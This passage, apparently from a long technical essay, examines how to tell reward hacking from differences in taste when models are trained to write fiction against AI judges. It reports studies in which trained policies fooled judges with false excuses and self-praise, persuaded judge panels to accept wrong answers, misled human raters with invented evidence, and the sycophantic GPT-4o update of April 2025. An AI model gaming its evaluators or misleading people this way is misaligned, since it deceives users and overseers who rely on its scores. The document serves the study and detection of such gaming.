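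Precision would also be lower early in training, when gaming is rare. If only 24 of 1,200 outputs (2%) were gamed and the error rates stayed the same, the system would catch about 19 of them and raise about 66 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Before stopping a run, a developer should therefore check whether alarms are increasing and have people read some of the flagged outputs.

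### Tracking the correlation with people

The correlation detector caught 67% to 71% of the cases that the edits mostly missed. In the summary task, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last. With the open model Llama-3-70B as the judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The detector raises an alarm when the drop in correlation exceeds the average drop during an initial calibration phase by more than two standard deviations. Akter and colleagues report that the median alarm came three checkpoints before the human win rate dropped below 50%.

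The alarms for the summary task came at checkpoints 4 and 3. But the published protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms before checkpoint 6. If people noticed the decline at checkpoint 7, an alarm at checkpoint 6 would give one checkpoint of warning instead of three. The detector also needs human scores throughout the run, although Akter and colleagues say it needs no new labels after calibration. A developer who had those scores could calculate the win rate, so the correlation is worth tracking only if it gives an earlier warning.

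A falling correlation also has an innocent explanation. If the judge's error is independent of quality, the correlation is

standard deviation of quality / √(variance of quality + variance of error).

With a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.65 for error, the correlation is 0.84. If training then fixes the worst summaries, halving the spread of quality without changing the judge's errors, the correlation drops to 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.4225) = 0.61. Akter and colleagues measured the same two values with GPT-4, but in this example the policy has improved and the judge is no worse. Their human win rates did decline, so this probably isn't what happened in their runs. But the correlation alone couldn't have ruled it out, so a developer who tracks the correlation should also report how widely the human scores vary.

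The correlation can also miss gaming entirely. If every story uses the same trick and gains the same half point, the order of the scores and the distances between them stay the same, and so does the correlation. The share of replies that open with "Okay" could reach 100% without affecting it. Comparing the judge's average score with people's average would reveal the problem, because the judge's would rise while people's stayed flat.

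### When form is part of the content

Removing the bullet points from a summary usually doesn't change what it says, but a poem's form is part of its content. The critic Cleanth Brooks argued in *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947) that a paraphrase can't capture what a poem means, and he called the belief that it can "the heresy of paraphrase".

An automatic check can go badly wrong here. For example, a sonnet written out as a paragraph keeps every word, so a model that compares meanings would pass the edit. But removing the line breaks also removes the pauses and much of the effect of the rhymes. If the judge's score fell, the Evaluator Stress Test would count the fall as sensitivity to format, when the judge may have recognized that the poem was better before. Similar problems arise when a joke is told in a different order or a photograph's colours are toned down.

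Damaging edits can mislead too. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of how readers respond to Czech poetry, treats playfulness and imagination as marks of nonsense verse. Readers rated machine-written nonsense poems lower for making sense (1.80) than machine-written modern poems (2.49), but nonsense verse is supposed to make less sense, so restoring the sense would spoil the poem. Heilig's test therefore suits a judge of realistic fiction much better than a judge of surrealist verse.

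Some edits avoid the difficulty because they leave the work itself unchanged. A developer can change only the label that tells the judge whether a person or an AI wrote the text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that this alters how both people and models judge the same literary features, and that the effect is stronger in models. A developer can also swap the order of two stories or rename a file. With pictures, an edit too small to notice, such as a shift of one pixel, can't affect how beautiful anyone finds them. If the score changes by more than a trivial amount, the change is an error whatever one's taste.

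When readers can notice an edit, the developer should compare the training judge's preference with the readers' preference instead of expecting the judge to have none. If readers prefer the sonnet to its prose version in 80% of comparisons and the judge does in 82%, the judge's sensitivity to line breaks is no cause for concern. If readers prefer an ornate opening to a plain one in 55% of comparisons and the judge does in 90%, the judge overvalues ornate openings relative to those readers. This requires human judgements again, but only for a few hundred pairs per feature, and the developer can reuse them for every checkpoint as long as the policy's use of the feature stays similar.

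### Controlling for length and style

A statistical correction can adjust for a feature such as length without rewriting any outputs. It estimates how strongly the feature affects the judge's choices, then calculates what the win rate would be if both outputs had the same amount of it. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's organizers introduced a version called style control, which added length and counts of headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking.

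With length alone, the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(q + w × x))),

where q is A's advantage apart from length, x is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and w is the weight that the judge's choices imply for length. The calculation fits q and w to many comparisons. It needs pairs with different values of x, because if one model's stories were always longer by the same proportion, no amount of data could separate the effect of length from the model's other advantages.

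For example, suppose a trained policy's stories run to 600 words and an early checkpoint's run to 400, so x is 200/1,000 = 0.2. The training judge prefers the trained policy's story 65% of the time, which corresponds to q + w × x = 0.62. If w is 2, length contributes 0.4 and leaves 0.22 for q. At equal length, the trained policy would win about 55% of the time, so most of its apparent advantage came from length.

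But the correction treats everything associated with length as irrelevant, and some of it may be real merit. If the early checkpoint's stories were short because they stopped before the ending, controlling for length would remove the later checkpoint's credit for finishing its stories. On LitBench's Reddit forum, the longer story won 65% of the time, which could mean that readers reward length or that a well-developed plot takes more words. Controlling for ornateness in poetry would be worse, because it could remove much of what the poet was trying to achieve. Statistical control is therefore unreliable when style is part of the quality, and controlled edits have a related problem when changing the form damages the content.

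A smaller correction removes only the part of the judge's preference for length that the intended readers don't share. The developer has these readers judge the same pairs and estimates their weight for length too. If their weight is 0.5, the judge's excess is 1.5, which accounts for 0.3 of the 0.62. Subtracting that leaves 0.32, or a win rate of about 58%.

Even comparing the weights that readers and the judge give each feature can miss a flaw when two features are correlated. Readers might prefer longer stories for their plots while the judge scores them higher for their length, and length would then have the same weight for both. A policy could exploit this by padding its stories. An edit can test for the flaw directly, by adding 100 empty words to a story and checking whether the judge's score rises while readers lose interest.

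## When the reference judge is fooled as well

Comparing scores exposes gaming only when the reference judge reacts differently from the training judge. If a trick works on both, the two scores rise together and the training looks successful.

### A run that looked like progress

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale produced this result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. Here the gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the open OpenAI model that served as the strong training judge in the medical experiment. It reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its judgements to train smaller judges, all based on the open Qwen3 models. Some learned to give a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, learned to imitate the gold judge's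 written reasoning as well as its scores.

The researchers then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests. Almost every policy came close to the maximum score from its training judge. When that judge didn't reason, the gold score eventually fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty on KL divergence.

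With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only the two curves would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The policy consistently avoided the task. It gave false reasons for not doing what the user had asked and praised its own response, which fooled the gold judge. The judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation, because policies had tried it in preliminary tests. The researchers rewrote the instructions several more times to target this trick, but the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still didn't detect it.

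The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, which compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's difficult prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%, compared with 86.8% for o3. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. This second policy misrepresented what the user had asked for, which made the competing answer look incomplete.

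GPT-4.1 would have passed the usual tests of independence. It belongs to a different model family from the Qwen3 training judge, it compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and it took no part in the training. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so the experiment doesn't show how many models from other developers have the weakness. The policies based on the other two starting models also did less well on Arena-Hard-V2.

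### Why agreement on fixed data predicted so little

Before using the small judges for training, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each one agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Multiplied by 100, this gives 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The results hardly predicted what would happen in training:

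| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| 4B, learned to reason from the scores alone | 85.10 | Low |
| 8B, learned to reason from the scores alone | 85.99 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | Low |

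The judge with the highest agreement still led to a low gold score. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, led to opposite results.

A fixed test set consists mostly of ordinary answers, so it can't predict much about training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a manipulative trick. A random sample of 738 answers then has a 48% chance of containing no such answer, and a single one would barely affect the agreement. Training can make the trick appear in every answer, and the score then depends almost entirely on how the judges react to it.

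Both successful judges in the table learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential. But a small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its blind spots, so a policy that fools one would fool the other. Researchers could test this explanation by training the small judge on a different model's reasoning and checking whether policies trained against it still fool GPT-OSS-120B.

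A fixed test is more informative when it compares a judge with known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Policies were less successful at fooling judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But judges that differed little at the start could differ greatly later. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters initially scored a right answer above a wrong one 83%, 84% and 89% of the time. Late in training, the policy had removed 85%, 67% and 37% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers.

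### Wrong answers that persuade several judges

Liu and colleagues suggest making judges more robust through measures such as adversarial training and panels of different judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a panel on school mathematics, where a hidden answer key can show whether the judges are wrong about the same answers.

A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without the answer key, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had limited the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so it had many wrong answers to make persuasive. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason normally and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 percentage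 points.

The errors also persuaded judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel failed mostly because each member accepted too many wrong answers. Even if the three had made independent errors at the same rates, about 47% of the wrong answers would still have passed. Training the policy directly against the panel didn't help either.

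Changing the procedure was far more effective. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while checking it, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself and then only had to check whether the two answers matched. A judge of fiction could also write its own story first, but it couldn't grade by matching, because a good story can differ from the judge's.

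### When people are the reference

The outputs in Liu and colleagues' study would not have fooled a human reader. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can also produce errors that people miss (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward that imitates human judgements.

They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of arguments for an answer. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

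Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each answer, could read the passage, and were shown an argument in the answer's favour. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

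| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters approved more outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the raters' specificity fell from about 53% to 30%. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote.

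Wen and colleagues could identify the raters' errors because both tasks had right answers. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the answers to the questions, and an average of 34 tests checked each program.

But the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

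Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer policy and let it reason step by step. The reward rose again, and this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. They then shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restricting the passages therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but does not by itself explain why its accuracy fell.

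Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because people checking a long article in a hurry don't read all of it either. But their paper hadn't mentioned the missing text and presented the setup as ordinary RLHF. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on whether people can be misled, because the raters did accept more of the wrong outputs, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. Anyone who plans to use human raters as the reference should take the raters' errors seriously, even if the training was unusual.

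### What is missing for creative work

Studies of creative writing usually report which text people preferred, without any way to tell whether the text fooled them. *RLMR* (2025), for example, trained models to write creatively while following instructions. It reports that people significantly preferred the results and that its training curves show no reward hacking. Both findings would look the same if the policy had learned phrases that impress both the reward model and hurried readers.

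*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some reason to worry that the reference judge can be fooled too. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common on a test about advising shoppers. Critics fault R1's fiction for empty rhetoric too. But the ratings measured satisfaction with an assistant, so they don't show how readers would respond to a story.

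Researchers could answer the question by having readers judge stories a policy wrote before and after training, first quickly and then carefully. No published study seems to have done this with a policy trained against a judge of fiction. Until one does, developers have to rely on checks that don't require two judges to disagree, and each can miss some reward hacking.

### Reading the outputs

The easiest check is the one that exposed Liu and colleagues' policy. It needs a random sample, which shows what the policy normally writes, and the highest-scoring outputs, where a trick that raises the score is most likely to appear.

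A small random sample can miss a rare trick. If 5% of outputs use it, a sample of 50 will include at least one example 92% of the time. If only 1% use it, the chance is 39%. Even if someone reads 100 random outputs and finds nothing, the trick could still be in about 3% of all outputs. Reading the highest-scoring outputs helps find rare tricks but doesn't show how common they are.

In the story-writing run by Baldo and colleagues, a reader could have noticed problems early. By step 15, the language model that inspected samples had flagged two faults: dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and garbled text in the middle of sentences. At step 85 it also flagged a subtler habit, in which the stories invent a whole society just to teach a single emotional lesson. A person who read one such story might take it for an ambitious allegory.

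Reading the outputs doesn't expose reward hacking when they persuade the reader as well as the judge. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples are as easy to mislead as anyone else.

### Giving raters more time and more to compare

Slower reading should help when a trick depends on the judge being rushed. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters who had three minutes used all of it and often got the answer wrong, while the answer key came from people with no time limit.

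A developer can test for this by giving the same pairs of stories to two groups of readers. Suppose the trained policy wins 60% of 400 comparisons when readers have three minutes, but 48% when they have as long as they like. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the policy's advantage would depend on quick reading.

Judges can put in more effort and still be fooled. The students in the programming study spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes because they were looking in the wrong places.

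Raters may do better if they also see what could be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. Among the answers they believed, the share that were wrong was lowest when they had seen arguments both for and against the answer, and very high when they had seen only arguments in favour. A critic's objections could help readers of fiction in the same way, though a clever objection might also turn them against a good story.

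Showing each rater ten stories at once helps expose repetition, but no number of examples will reveal a fault that readers like every time they see it.

### Bringing in a different kind of judge

Adding another language model to rate quality gives little protection, because a whole panel may provide only about as much information as two independent judges. Judging without the rubric can expose criteria the rubric is missing, but a false excuse that fools a model with the rubric may also fool it without one.

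Simple counts can help when a judge is fooled, because they don't depend on an opinion of the writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) measured how much unnecessary explanation and self-praise models added to their creative writing. These additions were about seven times as long in a model trained with an ordinary reward model as in one trained with the paper's own method. However, someone first has to think of what to count.

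Another option is to change the judge's task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two copies of a policy argue before a weaker judge, which decides between them. The researchers could measure the result because they had the right answers. With fiction, both copies might simply become better at arguing.

For stories, a developer could adapt Zhou's idea by having a model describe what happens, including what the main character wants and what stands in the way, before the story is graded. The model can't do this if the policy has written an excuse instead of a story. This check is untested, and it would pass a dull story with a clear plot and might fail a good story without much plot.

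A panel's own behaviour can also give warning signs. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) combines three of them into a risk score: an uncertain panel, judges whose confidence doesn't fit the other judges' views, and verdicts that depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time overall, and 19.5% of the time on the half of the comparisons with the lowest risk scores.

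This improvement is useful and needs no human labels, and Ba and colleagues report that the score also finds some errors on which the judges largely agree. But the method estimates the right verdict from the judges' consensus, so a comparison will look safe if a trick firmly convinces every judge, whichever response they see first and whatever rubric they use.

### Planting outputs that are known to be bad

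A developer can also mix bad outputs into what the reference judge or the human raters see, without telling them. Good candidates are an essay that never addresses its topic, a mystery without a solution, and examples of any trick that has already turned up. If the raters approve 12 of 40 planted failures, their true rate of approving such outputs is probably between 18% and 45%, and their approval of the policy's outputs is much weaker evidence of quality than it seemed.

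This check can show that a judge is unreliable, but a judge that rejects every planted failure may still accept one that nobody anticipated. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at separating flawed programs from sound ones when tested on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But a version of it did little better than guessing on the errors produced by Wen and colleagues' own training.

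### Waiting for later outcomes

The last resort is to check what readers do after the first impression has worn off, such as whether they finish the story, ask for another or still recommend it a month later. A phrase that impresses for half a second probably won't affect these choices much. This evidence arrives late, though, and the price of the service or the time of year can also influence it.

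Developers may also be tempted to train on the outcomes. Once an outcome becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to game it like any other score. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they accept that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

Even an outcome measure that isn't used in training can mislead if dissatisfied readers drop out of the data. Suppose 60 of 100 readers rate a story service 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it 3, for an average of 6. If those 40 cancel their subscriptions, the average rises to 8 although no story has improved. To avoid this, the developer has to follow everyone who received the first stories, including those who left.

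## Deciding whether a gap is gaming or a difference in taste

Suppose a story-writing policy has trained for 1,000 steps. The training judge rates its stories higher than before, and a carefully chosen reference judge rates them lower. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the policy has gamed the training judge or moved towards a style that one judge likes and the other doesn't.

### Two views of the gap

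On one view, such a gap only ever reflects a difference in taste. Hume sets out the argument for this view, and then replies to it, in *Æsthetic Principles Are Universal*, an abridged reprint of his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". According to the argument, "all sentiment is right" because a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas an opinion about a fact can fail to match the fact.

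A modern defender of this view can say that quality is nothing beyond what informed judges prefer, and that informed judges prefer different things. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) summarizes psychological research on why people can rationally disagree about the same evidence. They may define the problem differently, give the same features different weights, or disagree about how the evidence arose. If one group of careful readers values atmosphere above plot and another does the opposite, then on this view no further fact makes either group mistaken. A gap between their judgements shows only whose judgement the training optimized, and calling it "gaming" just expresses dislike of the other group's taste.

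People who hold the opposing view also accept that beauty isn't a property of the text. They need to assume only that readers can be wrong about their own tastes. A reader may pick a story for its first paragraph, then read on and regret the choice without relying on anyone else's standard. If training fills stories with things that readers approve of at first and reject later, the gain is gaming by those readers' own judgement.

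*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives this view some support. It argues that raters' answers can reflect stable preferences, weak preferences formed partly in response to the question, or no preference at all. A win rate counts all these answers equally.

Hume's position was closer to this second view. He thought nobody would take a reader seriously who rated the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains how he could think this without believing that feelings are true or false. His standard is the joint verdict of good critics, whom he identifies by their good sense, delicacy, practice, experience of comparing works and freedom from prejudice. A developer can help raters meet some of these criteria by giving them more to read and compare, and by hiding who wrote each text.

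But Hume also allowed for differences in taste where nobody is at fault. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the critics' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these blameless differences, rather than because the critics agree.

A reader's second judgment of a story can be worse than their first. They may withdraw their approval because they learn that a machine wrote it, or because a clever critic makes them feel naive. A withdrawn verdict should therefore count only if the reader would agree that the new conditions were fairer, for example because they had more time or more stories to compare.

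With that restriction, a developer can act without settling what quality is. If the people whom the training was meant to please withdraw their approval under fairer conditions, the gain was gaming. If their approval survives, the gap is a difference in taste, and the developer has to decide whose taste to serve. Five tests help to tell which:

| Test | Result that suggests gaming | Result that suggests a difference in taste |
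|---|---|---|
| Look for stable groups of raters | All groups dislike the later outputs | The same people keep liking them, and others keep disliking them |
| Increase the optimization pressure | Even raters who share the training judge's taste turn against the outputs | Those raters like the outputs more and more |
| Give raters longer exposure | The preference fades | The preference lasts |
| Compare outputs for unrelated prompts | They share phrases or compositions that don't fit the prompts | They share a style but still vary with the prompt |
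| Bring in new judges | New raters from the intended audience see no gain | The intended audience sees a gain, and only outsiders don't |

### Finding stable groups

The first test needs each rater's individual choices, because an average can hide a split between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing individual choices for this reason. It cites HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that at first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

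Any set of raters will appear to split if someone groups them by their own choices. Suppose 40 readers each compare 50 pairs, and the developer puts the 20 who chose the trained policy most often into one group. Even if all 40 had chosen by coin toss, the two groups would have picked the trained policy about 56% and 44% of the time. The developer should therefore give the same groups 50 new pairs. If the choices were random, both groups will now pick the trained policy about 50% of the time. If one group picks it 70% of the time and the other 30%, their tastes differ.

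*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model for the same purpose. It lets each subpopulation have its own right answer but still treats some annotators as less reliable than others, to distinguish careless answers from differences in taste.

A split among the raters can also explain the gap. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that standard training pools everyone's choices into a single reward, and that the pooling method determines whose interpretations the model can still learn from. If pooling overrode the dissatisfied group's preferences when the developer built the training judge, the policy may be doing what the majority wanted.

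Judges and people disagree somewhat before any training. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with average human ratings, and LLM judges' scores had one of about 0.31. A developer should measure the gap at the starting checkpoint before blaming training for it.

### Adding pressure and time

A gap that grows with optimization pressure can come from a difference in taste as well as from gaming. As a policy trains towards ornate prose, readers who like plain prose will like its stories less, even if everyone who likes ornate prose is pleased. The most informative raters are therefore those who share the training judge's taste. To find them, the developer can have readers compare stories from the starting model, pick the readers who agree with the training judge most often, and again check the match on new pairs.

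Suppose these sympathetic readers prefer the trained policy's stories 65% of the time at step 200. If the figure rises to 72% at step 600 and 75% at step 1,000, the policy is giving them more of what they like. If it falls to 58% and then 44%, even they like the stories less as training continues, so a difference in taste can't explain the judge's rising score.

Longer exposure is harder to test because familiarity by itself changes how much people like something. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, some four times as often as others. Exposure made the students like the paintings more. If exposure always had this effect, a developer could learn nothing about quality from a second look.

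Meskin and his co-authors ran their own exposure experiment with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work a reviewer had called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, people liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more often. This suggests that exposure can reduce a shallow appeal, although results for a single painter are weak evidence.

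Ratings also depend on how they are collected. In research reviewed in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, and to rise when people see the images repeatedly but judge them only at the end. In an experiment from *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, however, people with little experience of art came to like difficult portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them, though there were only 12 such people in each condition. Taste also drifts without any intervention, and *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* reports relatively low consistency over time.

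Readers should therefore re-rate the starting model's stories as well as the trained model's. Suppose they rate the trained model's stories 7.0 at first and 5.8 a week later, and the starting model's stories 6.2 and then 6.0. The trained model's lead of 0.8 has become a deficit of 0.2. If both ratings had fallen by 1.2, the lead would have survived, and the drop would have come from readers being tired of rereading.

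### Sameness and new judges

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured sameness in the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, while training it to write fiction. With a fixed rubric, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell to 73% of its starting value. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and some stories contained stray symbols mid-sentence. The symbols are easy to rule out as a difference in taste, because hardly anyone would want them. The repetition is harder to classify, since a client may want a house style.

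Their theory also explains why sameness can halt progress. Suppose the policy writes two stories and a judge picks one. If the judge is equally accurate on all pairs, the expected gain over picking at random is

average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − ½).

If two stories typically differ by 10 points and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, following the judge gains 2 points on average over choosing at random. If the stories have become so alike that they differ by 1 point, the gain is 0.2. If the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors and the judge is now right only 40% of the time, following the judge when stories differ by 10 points loses 1 point on average. So a reference score that levels off may only mean that the policy's outputs have become alike, while a falling score is more likely to mean that the judge tends to prefer the worse story.

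The test with new judges comes from Hume, who observed that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but that the popularity ends when posterity or foreigners read the work. A developer can apply this test by recruiting readers who have seen none of the earlier stories. These readers should belong to the intended audience, because an outsider's dislike may only reflect a different taste. Judgments from new language models are weaker evidence, since the policy that made excuses in Liu and colleagues' experiment also fooled a model it had never trained against.

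### An invented case with 200 human judgements

In an invented example, a developer compares a trained policy's stories with those of the starting model. During training, the policy's win rate has risen from 50% to 68% with the training judge, and from 50% to 56% with a panel of other models. Readers from the intended audience prefer the trained policy's story in 98 of 200 pairs, or 49%.

The standard error of the readers' win rate is

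√(0.49 × 0.51 / 200) = 0.035,

so the 95% interval is 49% plus or minus about 7 points, or 42% to 56%.

The training judge's 68% is far outside this interval, so the readers clearly didn't see most of the improvement it found. The panel's 56% is at the very edge. The readers' result is compatible with a true win rate of 55%, which would mean the stories had improved, and with one of 43%, which would mean they had got worse, so it doesn't show that the stories are no better.

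To tell 55% from 50%, the developer needs many more pairs. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number is

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. With 200 pairs, the chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% is about 29%. About 190 pairs are enough if the true rate is 60%, but you need about 4,900 if it is 52%.

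These figures assume independent judgements. If 26 readers judge 30 pairs each, some will consistently like the new style and others will consistently dislike it. With a correlation of just 0.05 between two judgements by the same reader, 780 judgements carry as much information as 780 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) = 318 independent ones. It is better to have many readers judge a few pairs each.

After the first 200 pairs, the developer may conclude that readers rate the policy less favourably than the training judge does, but can't tell whether the policy improved, declined or stayed the same. Suppose a new study with 780 independent judgements also gives 49%. The interval is then about 45.5% to 52.5%, which rules out a win rate as high as 55%.

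Even this larger study can't determine whether gaming or a difference in taste caused the gap. If the readers split into two groups, and on new pairs one group chooses the trained policy's stories 68% of the time and the other 30%, the policy has pleased one audience at the expense of another. If no group prefers the new stories, not even the readers who shared the training judge's taste at the start, and most of the stories now open in the same way, the developer can fairly call the proxy's gain gaming. If the results are mixed, the developer can report only that the gap is real and its cause is unknown.

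### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most of the evidence before the release was favourable. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test material, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody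 explicitly flagged and no test in the release process measured.

OpenAI had to choose whether to act on the favourable numbers or a vague complaint. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

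The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Someone who holds the first view could say that the experts and the users just had different tastes. OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes close to this when it says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But it also blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which is an argument about approval that doesn't last. Neither post gives figures showing that the users who liked the model in the A/B test later changed their minds, so the public evidence doesn't prove that they did.

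OpenAI had a simpler reason to call the release a failure. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had written down part of its target before the release, so users' enjoyment wasn't enough to show that the release had succeeded. The developer of a story-writing model can do the same by listing, before training, the traits it would reject in a story even if readers liked them.

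Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial with volunteers. In its first post, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. Letting users choose a personality allows for differences in taste, while the other changes are meant to catch behaviour that no personality should have.

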